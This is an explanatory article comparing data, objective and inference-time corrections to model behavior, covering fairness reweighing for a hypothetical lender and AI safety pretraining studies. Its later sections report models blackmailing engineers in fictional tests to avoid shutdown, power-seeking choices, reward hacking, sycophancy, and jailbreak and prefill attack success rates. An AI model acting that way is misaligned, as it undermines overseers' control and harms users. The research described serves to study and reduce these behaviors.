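# Choosing where to intervene on a model's behavior: training data, training objective, or the finished model

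## Three places to change what a model does

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and chatbots run on language models, which are very large models that produce text. Sometimes a model does something its developers don't want, such as rejecting reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another, or agreeing with a user who has made a mistake. The developers can then change the examples, change what training rewards, or leave training alone and adjust the finished model. Developers and researchers disagree about which to try first. Much of the disagreement is about what happens later, when the model is trained further or used with different people, or when an outsider wants to check the work.

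Fairness research, the study of models whose decisions treat groups of people unequally, has the longest record of comparing the three places. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on correcting unfair models, the earliest from 2009. Researchers took up the question for language models later and added new kinds of correction, but a language model is made in much the same way as a bank's scoring model.

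### From examples to a finished model

To build a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, developers start with records of past borrowers. Each record holds some features (income, debts, earlier defaults) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the formula on the records, compares each prediction with the label, and turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. It then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In symbols, the goal is to find the weights θ that make the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) as small as possible, where x stands for the features, y for the label, f_θ(x) for the prediction and ℓ for the loss. The quantity that training lowers or raises in this way is called the training objective.

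Once the developers stop training, they freeze the weights. The model then gives each new applicant a score, and a separate rule, usually a cut-off, turns the score into a yes or a no.

A language model goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller body of chosen material, often demonstrations of good answers. Many developers then add preference training, which rewards the answers that people, or another model, judge better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, fine-tuning supplies form and preference training supplies taste.

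Developers use preference training for qualities that are hard to demonstrate, such as politeness, where there is no single correct reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations. Judges compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges will favor. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores highly, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model rates its answers higher. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

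Not every current model takes this route. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the full training of six open models. The team pretrained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, to predict the next token, first on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen text. Next, they trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, with an automatic verifier scoring each attempt. They merged the five into one model and finished by fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They used preference pairs only on two of the smaller models, to stop them from repeating themselves in loops. So "what training rewards" may be determined by human judgment or by a program that checks whether the task got done.

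The operator of a language model can still influence its answers after the weights are fixed. One way is to use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. Another is activation editing, which alters the model's internal numerical state while it runs to strengthen or remove a concept.

### The three layers

Each of these stages offers a place for a correction, and "layer" is a convenient word for it. (A neural network also has layers in another sense, the successive steps of its computation. Those are network layers.)

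A correction at the data layer changes which examples the model learns from, or how much each one counts. Fairness researchers call this pre-processing. They may relabel doubtful records, delete or duplicate some, or give extra weight to combinations of group and label that are too rare in the data. At the objective layer, developers keep the examples as they are and change what the model is trained to predict, or what training penalizes or rewards. Fairness researchers call this in-processing. Hort and colleagues describe two common forms, a penalty that adds a term for discrimination to the loss and a constraint that sets a level of bias training may not exceed. The inference layer covers everything that happens after the weights are fixed. For a scoring model, that mostly means changing the cut-off, which fairness researchers call post-processing. For a language model, it also includes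 prompts and activation edits.

Which layer someone chooses depends partly on what they can access. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper behind an open-source fairness toolkit, sorts its methods by whether the user may modify the training data, may modify the learning procedure, or can only treat the model as a black box. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, make the same distinctions and add that some adjustments to a finished model require access to its internals. A bank that buys its scoring model from a vendor may be able to intervene only at the inference layer.

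Researchers have mostly had full access, and their publications reflect it. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues found, 212 work on the objective, 123 on the data and only 56 on the finished model, with 70 combining more than one. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, which is a poor guide to what works best. They also leave out language models, since the survey covers only classifiers for tabular data.

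### Where the boundaries blur

The line between changing the data and changing the objective is not always clear. Suppose a developer wants one record to count three times. She can add two more copies of it to the data or multiply its loss by three. Training minimizes the same total loss either way, so the two corrections are equivalent. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, places reweighing on the border between the two categories. Some methods compute the weights from the records beforehand, while others train a classifier, learn the weights from it and then retrain. Papers also differ on where to place FairBatch, a method that adjusts the make-up of each small batch of examples during training. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) lists it under pre-processing, while *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022)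 discusses it with in-processing. Example weights are easiest to treat as part of the data, however the developer arrives at them.

Preference training has a similar ambiguity. The judges' comparisons are data, and a developer can filter or correct them like any other data. But they also define what counts as a good answer, and the reward model trained on them serves as the objective. A change to what the judges reward therefore belongs to the objective layer.

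Terms also differ between literatures. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses four stages instead of three. It classifies prompts as pre-processing, along with some methods that remove a concept from the model's internal representations. Its "pre-processing" covers changes to the model's input, whether in training or in use. But a prompt to a finished chatbot acts after the weights are fixed, so it belongs in the inference layer.

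Most of these cases can be classified by asking two questions. The first is whether the correction has to run every time someone uses the model. If it does, it belongs to the inference layer. If the correction is in the weights instead, the second question is whether the developers changed the training examples or the way training scores the model's output.

The questions help with inoculation prompting, which looks like ordinary prompting but uses the added instruction only during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained language models on flawed examples with an instruction that asked for the flaw, then left the instruction out when the models were used. In one experiment they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the reviews so that those mentioning ambiance had a score of 3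 or 4 and all others had a lower score. A model can do well on this data by learning that ambiance means a good review, but it will then do badly on test reviews that reverse the pattern. When the training prompts told the model to score reviews with ambiance higher, the finished model did much better on the reversed test. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Instructions about other concepts, such as food or shoe size, worked far less well, so the gain did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

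By the two questions, this is a data-layer correction, because the prompt is half of each training example and is absent when people use the model. But the weights can still retain the bad behavior. Tan and colleagues, in a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), fine-tuned models on insecure computer code under an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but a system prompt as short as "You are evil" brought the bad behavior back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking, where a model in reinforcement learning earns its reward without doing the task.

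One case is hard to classify. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses a vector, a direction in the model's internal state associated with a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers subtract the vector while a finished model generates text, which is plainly a correction at the inference layer. They also add the same vector during fine-tuning on data that teaches the trait, then measure how the resulting model behaves. Adding the vector changes neither the examples nor the scoring rule, but it does change which weights produce a low loss, so it fits best, though loosely, in the objective layer.

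### A lender with a gap

A hypothetical lender can illustrate all three layers. It has 2,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B, and its model sorts them into three bands. A default costs the lender three times what a repaid loan earns. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit, a loan to someone who repays with probability p earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%.

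| Band | Share who repay | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 500 | 200 | +0.6 |
| Middle | 60% | 300 | 400 | −0.6 |
| Low | 20% | 200 | 400 | −2.2 |

The lender approves only the high band. Of those 700 borrowers, 630 repay and 70 default, for a profit of 630 − 210 = 420 units.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied a real case using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. At a common cut-off of 620, 82% of people did not default, which suits a lender for whom a bad loan costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as a missed good one. With the same cut-off for everyone, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not have defaulted.

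The simplest measure of how unequally the invented lender treats the two groups is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favorable decisions. If Ŷ = 1 means approval, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to the measure on two grounds. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving good borrowers in one group and careless ones in the other at matching rates. Second, it can rule out perfect decisions. In the example, 670 members of A and 500 of B would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight who approved exactly those people would still violate demographic parity.

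The true positive rate avoids both problems because it covers only deserving cases. Here, it is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves. Group A has 450 + 180 + 40 = 670 such applicants across the three bands, and the lender approves the 450 in the high band, a rate of 67.2%. Group B has 180 + 240 + 80 = 500, and the lender approves 180, or 36%. A reliable borrower in group B is therefore little more than half as likely to get a loan as one in group A.

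Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate here is the share of applicants who would default but get a loan. With Y = 1 for repayment and Y = 0 for default, P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = y) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = y) for both values of y. The lender fails this condition too, with false positive rates of 15.2% for A (50 of 330) and 4% for B (20 of 500). Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

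The lender's model is accurate. Middle-band applicants in either group repay 60% of the time. The gap arises because 64% of group B's reliable borrowers are in the two lower bands, against 33% of group A's, and the measures cannot show why. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They construct two worlds with the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the best score depends on group membership, and in the other it depends only on something like wealth. No measure that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two worlds. In real data, an apparent gap may also be noise if a group is small, as Ferrara (2026) stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

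Each layer offers the lender a way to narrow its gap, at its own price.

### What a correction has to withstand

All these figures depend on the population as well as the model. If a recession cut the high band's repayment rate from 90% to 75%, the same 700 approvals would earn nothing, and the true positive rates would move to 63.0% and 31.9%, even with the same model. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) expresses it as an inequality between the joint distributions of features, group and label at the source of the training data and at the place of use. The change may be in any of these three variables or in the relations between them.

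Because of that possibility, the first test of a correction is robustness, or whether it keeps working when inputs, populations or later training change. An experimenter can measure the unwanted behavior in the corrected model, then fine-tune the model on unrelated material or move it to a new population, and measure again.

Generalization concerns what a model does in situations that the correction never covered. A correction can last through years of retraining and still generalize badly, although the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, treats "robustness or generalizability" as one property. Experimenters test generalization by leaving some kinds of situation out of the correction and seeing how the model behaves in them. For example, Wichers and colleagues took a model that had learned to praise users for correct solutions to greatest-common-divisor problems and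 checked whether it would also endorse users' wrong answers, both on those problems and on other tasks.

The third test, auditability, is whether someone other than the developer can establish what changed and what the change did, which takes inspection as much as experiment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that this depends on how a system is designed and what its makers disclose. The K2 Team released training data, logs and 380 intermediate checkpoints along with its models, so an outsider could in principle trace a correction at any layer. Most developers of open models release the weights but disclose little about the training data.

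Even the invented lender would be hard to audit. An outsider with its complete files could quickly confirm the approval rates of 50% and 20%, but not the true positive rates, which depend on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Those people never got a loan. Hardt and colleagues could estimate such rates only because their data recorded defaults on any account the credit bureau knew of.

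## The argument for changing the training data

A model learns its habits from its training examples. Training lowers the loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the patterns in those examples, including patterns nobody wanted. People who favor changing the data therefore argue that keeping a fault out of the examples removes the need to suppress it later. For example, a lender's model has no link between group B and default to learn if the lender's records don't contain one, and developers don't need to train a language model to stop helping with fraud if it never learned to help.

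Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this case for language models in *Safety Pretraining*, where they write that "alignment is *not* unlearning". Fine-tuning can teach a model to withhold harmful material, they argue, but the material stays in the weights, and a clever prompt or unrelated later training can bring it out again. Under their Outer Onion Hypothesis, later training can peel away risks near the surface of a model's behavior but can't reach those the model absorbed early in pretraining.

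Fairness researchers make their own version of this argument. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, trace two well-known problems to biased records. The first is that making a model fairer usually makes it look less accurate. The second is the impossibility theorem: unless groups repay loans at equal rates or the predictions are perfect, no model can equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of its approvals all at once. Leininger and colleagues imagine a world in which group membership has no causal effect on repayment, so both groups repay at the same rate. All three measures could then be equal across groups. On this view, the trade-offs come from the data and should be removed there.

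### How developers change the data

*Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes the classic methods for tables of records. Suppression deletes the group column, massaging relabels records, resampling duplicates or drops them, and reweighing changes how much each one counts. Suppression would not help the invented lender, because applicants in the same band repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

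For text, one method is counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of an example with the group swapped, so that "the nurse finished her shift" appears alongside "the nurse finished his shift". A model trained on both equally often can't lower its loss by assuming that nurses are women. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to find out how much of a model's gender bias comes from the way its training text pairs professions with pronouns. They started with a copy of a model saved partway through pretraining. In the text the model had been trained on next, they found documents mentioning the professions in a bias test, swapped the pronouns, and trained the saved copy on the edited text. The test measures whether a model is better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The documents they found did not fully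 explain the bias, so a developer could rewrite every document that looks responsible and still be left with some of it.

Developers routinely filter examples out of training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the developers removed sexual content, personal information and near-duplicates from the pretraining text and still did separate safety training afterward. The opposite approach is to add examples of the behavior developers want.

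### Reweighing the lender's records

Reweighing has an exact formula. For a record from group g with outcome y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y).

The weight's numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and its denominator is how common the combination actually is. The documentation for a Holistic AI software library describes the weight as the degree to which a record "has been deprived or favored". A weight above 1 boosts a combination that is too rare.

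Suppose the lender has complete records for 2,000 past applicants who match those in the example, half from each group. Of these, 1,170 (58.5%) repaid.

| Group and outcome | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 670 | 29.25% | 33.5% | 0.87 | 585 |
| A, defaulted | 330 | 20.75% | 16.5% | 1.26 | 415 |
| B, repaid | 500 | 29.25% | 25% | 1.17 | 585 |
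| B, defaulted | 500 | 20.75% | 25% | 0.83 | 415 |

In the weighted data, both groups repay 58.5% of the time, so group is no longer associated with outcome. The lender retrains its model on this data, with group membership as one of the features. In group B's middle band, the 240 people who repaid count as about 281 and the 160 who defaulted count as about 133, which raises the band's apparent repayment rate from 60% to 68%. The lender still turns these applicants down, because it only makes money on loans with a repayment probability above 75%. Group A's high band falls from 90% to 86%, which is still above that threshold. The lender approves the same 700 people as before, and the true positive rates stay at 67.2% and 36%. If group membership isn't a feature, the correction is even weaker, and the apparent repayment rate of the whole middle band rises from 60% to 61%.

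If a default cost only twice what a repaid loan earns, the break-even cut-off would be 66.7%. The same change to the data would then move all 400 people in B's middle band past the cut-off, and B's true positive rate would jump to 84%, well above A's. Those borrowers would still repay only 60% of the time, so the lender would lose an average of 0.2 units on each of them. The change can therefore have no effect or far too large an effect, depending on a cut-off that it doesn't alter.

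Defenders of reweighing can fairly reply that three bands are unusually coarse. Real scores take many values, so there are usually some applicants just below the cut-off, and a modest shift in the estimates moves a few of them above it. Defenders can also point out that reweighing is meant to remove a statistical link from the data, which it did exactly, and not to produce a particular approval rate. A lender that wants a particular approval rate has to check the decisions as well.

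Leininger and colleagues go further and argue that the features should be corrected too. They estimate what an applicant's debt or requested loan would have been without the effects of group membership. In simulations and on American mortgage data, they found that models trained on the adjusted records could satisfy several fairness measures at once without losing predictive performance. But they measured performance in the hypothetical world without those effects. Suppose such an adjustment moved 300 people from B's middle band to the high band, giving both groups 500 people there. B's true positive rate would rise to 72%. But if those 300 people still repaid only 60% of the time, the lender would lose 180 of its 420 units of profit.

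Whether that is an error or a consequence of fairness depends on why group B repays less. Leininger and colleagues justify equal repayment rates by assuming that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and flawed data collection. A society may have good reasons to adopt that standard and to decide who should bear the cost, but the repayments a lender receives will still reflect the existing differences between the groups.

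### Why removing harmful text is not enough

Maini and colleagues tested their hypothesis by building SafeLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web documents for risk from 0 to 5 and compared several ways of treating the risky ones. For each model, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. They did this after fine-tuning the model on school math problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safe behavior.

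A model pretrained on the raw text had an attack success rate of 38.8%. The strictest filtering, which kept only documents with a score of 0, raised this to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding material worked better than filtering, and including moderately risky documents rewritten in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6%. Turning the worst documents into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%.

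Their best reported figure, about 8%, relies partly on a search procedure at inference. During pretraining, they marked harmful passages with a special tag. When the finished model generates text, the procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag. The tags seem to need to be introduced early, since the rate was about 30% when the team added them only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining.

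Several of the same researchers later studied when in pretraining the treatment should begin. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on safe text and added the rewritten documents and refusals from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting after 20% or 60% worked best with ordinary text generation, while the tag-based search worked best when the treatment ran from the beginning. Even if the general argument for early treatment is right, starting as early as possible is not always best.

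In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University found a deeper reason why filtering falls short. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects so that they could control everything a model learned about it. They classed a statement that drug B leads to heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but classed naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure as harmful. They then removed every statement that ran in the harmful direction and pretrained a small model on the rest.

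The model could still infer the harmful answers because it had learned the side effects and, from harmless cases, how to go from an outcome back to a drug. After safety fine-tuning, it refused direct requests but complied 30.6% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer. After further harmless training, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome reduced both rates to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

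This is a serious problem for the simple form of the argument. A model learns more than its examples state, so it can still have a fault that the developer kept out of the data. Li and colleagues had more success when they inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of the filtered text and trained the model to produce such verdicts about its own answers. That cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and left accuracy at 75%. Their artificial world is tiny, but they also found that the method made a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on real web text harder to attack.

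### Text about AI and the behavior of AI

The web is full of stories about machines that turn on their makers, along with technical accounts of how an AI system might deceive people. A language model learns from all of it, and then its developers tell it that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, set out to discover whether such text makes models more likely to behave badly, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.)

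They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. The basic version used unfiltered text. For the filtered version, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies, fictional villains such as Skynet, or any intelligent machine together with words like "manipulates". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, which they replaced by repeating other text.

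The two remaining versions kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems facing a high-stakes choice, and the systems behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

The researchers used another AI model to help write 4,174 test questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals at people's expense. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and were not covered. All four versions then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15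 million conversations, and the same preference training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Version | Article questions, before fine-tuning | Textbook questions, before fine-tuning | Article questions, after preference training | The same, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
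| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both gave little further benefit once the models had been through the later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered one. These differences largely remained after another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning. Adding the examples late also worked. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the final rate of misaligned choices without the prompt was 15%, nearly as good as the 13% from including them from the beginning.

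Contrary to the theory, the model that had seen more bad behavior throughout pretraining behaved better than the unfiltered one after fine-tuning and preference training. When the researchers added the bad examples only late in pretraining, the model stayed worse, at about 45%. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target, but they have no settled explanation for the pattern.

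There are good reasons to be cautious about the headline figure. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting badly in a real job. GPT-5.2 also picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. The added documents closely resembled the test, and although the textbook questions guard against simple memorization, they cover the same kinds of dilemma. When the researchers tried fiction instead, such as classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, the effect was much weaker.

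The added documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. All four versions developed it. Adding the documents lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, scored 15% without any system prompt, so more thorough conventional training may achieve a similar result.

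### What the added documents can and can't settle

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One run used 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another used as many about badly behaved AIs, and a third used neither. The researchers then trained all three models to reason, using reinforcement learning on math and code but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the well-behaved and badly behaved documents mostly led to similar results, and both models did at least as well as the one trained without the documents. On tasks the models had to carry out, their average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic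 for the model, however the AIs in them behaved.

This is the best evidence against a strong reading of *Alignment Pretraining*, although it doesn't rule out a benefit from other documents or an earlier start. Training on documents that explain the reasons for good behavior has worked better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on text discussing a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. In a toy experiment, they trained one model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained it as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing that preference. Afterward, the first model's responses favored cheaper art and transport, while the second's favored more pro-American political positions.

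Li and colleagues then applied the method to a real problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Li and colleagues used documents to teach two open models a specification that dealt with self-preservation, and fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. The rate of harmful actions in tests of this kind fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor this fine-tuning alone came close to these results, though fine-tuning alone could match them in one of the models given enough demonstrations that included written reasoning.

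The documents seem to determine how a model interprets later examples that allow more than one reading. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the later examples are not neutral. Their models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit. After 190 million tokens of midtraining in favor of the charter, they fine-tuned one model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

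Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These are real gains, but they don't make midtraining a reliable safeguard. The researchers caution that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. Even so, their results count against the hope that good pretraining data makes later training less important, because a small mistake in the later examples undid much of the earlier training.

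### The cost of starting early

Even supporters of data-layer corrections concede that they are awkward to develop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls them potentially powerful, but warns that the experiments can be expensive and error-prone and that results come slowly. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000, even though they are tiny by commercial standards. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model can't easily repeat its pretraining.

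Changing the training data may also make a model less capable. Maini and colleagues reported that SafeLM did about as well on standard tests as models trained on raw text. But in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SafeLM and its conventional counterpart the same later training and found SafeLM substantially weaker on knowledge, common sense and math.

Their proposed remedy is to do safe pretraining once and transfer the result to other models. A conventionally pretrained model writes answers to safety-related prompts and is trained to match the probabilities SafeLM assigns to each next token. Fine-tuning on math then raised the attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for a model taught this way, compared with 11.6 points for one with ordinary safety training. The model taught by SafeLM also averaged 48% on the ability tests, compared with SafeLM's 27%.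 The method also worked on larger models from another family. However, it scores the student on how closely it matches a teacher, so a developer who uses it gets the benefits of better data by changing the training objective.

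## The argument for changing what training rewards

Training moves a model's weights in whatever direction improves its score. If the score depends only on how well a lender's model predicts repayment, training will narrow a gap between groups only by accident. If judges reward a chatbot for pleasing answers, it learns to give them, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025. People who favor changing the objective therefore argue for correcting the score. They can point to the invented lender, where reweighing the records removed the link between group and default but changed none of the 700 approvals. Reweighing doesn't use the approval decisions, whereas an objective can include them directly.

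Developers can add a term to the score when it measures the right thing but leaves something out, but they have to replace a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Penalties and constraints

The simplest addition is a penalty. Instead of minimizing the loss L(θ) alone, training minimizes

L(θ) + λ U(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, U(θ) measures unfairness, such as the gap in true positive rates, and λ sets its price. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ rises, training accepts more prediction errors in exchange for a smaller gap. Developers rarely know in advance which λ will produce which gap, so they train several models and choose among them.

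Developers can instead limit the gap U(θ) directly by minimizing L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest gap they will tolerate.

Both forms are technically difficult to train because an approval is a yes or a no. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so it doesn't show which direction narrows the gap. Many early methods therefore enforced something weaker, such as a lack of correlation between group and score. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) point out that these methods' guarantees usually hold only under strong assumptions about the data. They found a way to work with the decisions directly.

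### A lender that can't see the group

Suppose the lender may use group membership during training but not when it decides on an application. It then has to treat everyone in a band alike, which limits its options.

| Who gets a loan | Profit | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 420 | 67.2% | 36% | 31.2 |
| High and middle bands | 0 | 94.0% | 84% | 10.0 |
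| Everyone | −1,320 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Approving the middle band for everyone cuts the gap from 31.2 points to 10 and cuts profit from 420 to 0. The lender makes 700 extra loans and loses an average of 0.6 units on each. Of these loans, 400 go to group B and raise its true positive rate from 36% to 84%. The other 300 go to group A, where they lose 180 units and work against the correction by raising a rate that was already higher. A lender that could consider group membership when deciding could avoid these 300 loans, but one that ignores it can help group B only through a rule that also applies to group A.

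A better-designed objective can't avoid this tradeoff, because the model has no information within a band about which group an applicant belongs to. Real records often do contain hints, such as a zip code, which Agarwal and colleagues note is often correlated with race. Training that penalizes the gap can use these hints to narrow it with a smaller tradeoff, but the model is then using group membership indirectly, even though it isn't given the group.

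Another danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that refusing everyone earns the same as approving both bands and leaves no gap. If training maximizes profit minus λ times the gap in points, approving only the high band scores 420 − 31.2λ, approving both bands scores −10λ, and refusing everyone scores 0. Once λ passes about 13.5, refusing everyone has the highest score. No value of λ makes approving both bands the highest-scoring option. A developer who finds this absurd has to rule it out in the objective, for example by requiring that everyone the lender now approves stay approved. With that requirement, approving the middle band as well is the cheapest way to reduce the gap to 10 points, and it costs the entire profit.

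### Turning a constraint into weighted learning problems

Agarwal and colleagues devised a method that works in rounds to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint. It can use any ordinary learning algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each example.

First, the developer writes the fairness definition as a list of inequalities. For equal true positive rates, the list says that neither group's rate may differ from the overall rate by more than a small amount. Each inequality gets a multiplier, which is a price for violating it, and the method forms the sum

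error + Σ (multiplier × amount by which the inequality is violated).

The rest of the method works like a two-player game. One player picks the classifier that minimizes the sum. The other raises the multipliers on the inequalities that classifier violates, which increases the sum. The first player then picks a new classifier, and the method stops when neither player could gain more than a set amount by changing its choice.

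Picking the classifier is an ordinary learning problem, because the multipliers can be included in the loss for each example. In the lender's case, approving a reliable borrower from group B earns a bonus d, and approving one from group A incurs a penalty. The adjustments have to cancel out over the whole data set, so with 500 reliable borrowers in B and 670 in A, the penalty is (500/670)d, or about 0.75d. The learning algorithm needs no built-in fairness rule, since it simply trains on a weighted data set whose weights change from round to round.

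This makes the method similar to reweighing, but reweighing sets the weights once, from the counts in the records, while the reductions method keeps revising them based on the resulting model's decisions.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and the system draws one of them at random for each applicant. The method also works with profit in place of error. The total value of approving the high band is then 420 − 156d, which falls to zero when the bonus, d, reaches about 2.7. The value of approving the middle band is −420 + 106d, which doesn't become positive until the bonus is about 4. So as the bonus rises, the high band stops being worth approving before the middle band starts to be. If the lender tolerates a gap of 10 points, the best mixture approves the high band about 32% of the time and otherwise refuses everyone. This correctly solves the problem as specified,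 since it earns about 135 units, compared with 0 from adding the middle band. But it turns away two-thirds of the lender's best customers at random.

Many institutions would also object to a system that can give identical applicants different answers. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps a single classifier, which may be less accurate or less fair. With many groups, the grid becomes too large to search.

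In tests on four data sets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the reductions method matched or beat reweighing, relabeling and the adjustment of finished scores proposed by Hardt and colleagues, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing often left substantial disparities. Adjusting finished scores removed the disparities but sometimes caused more errors than the reductions method at a similar level of fairness.

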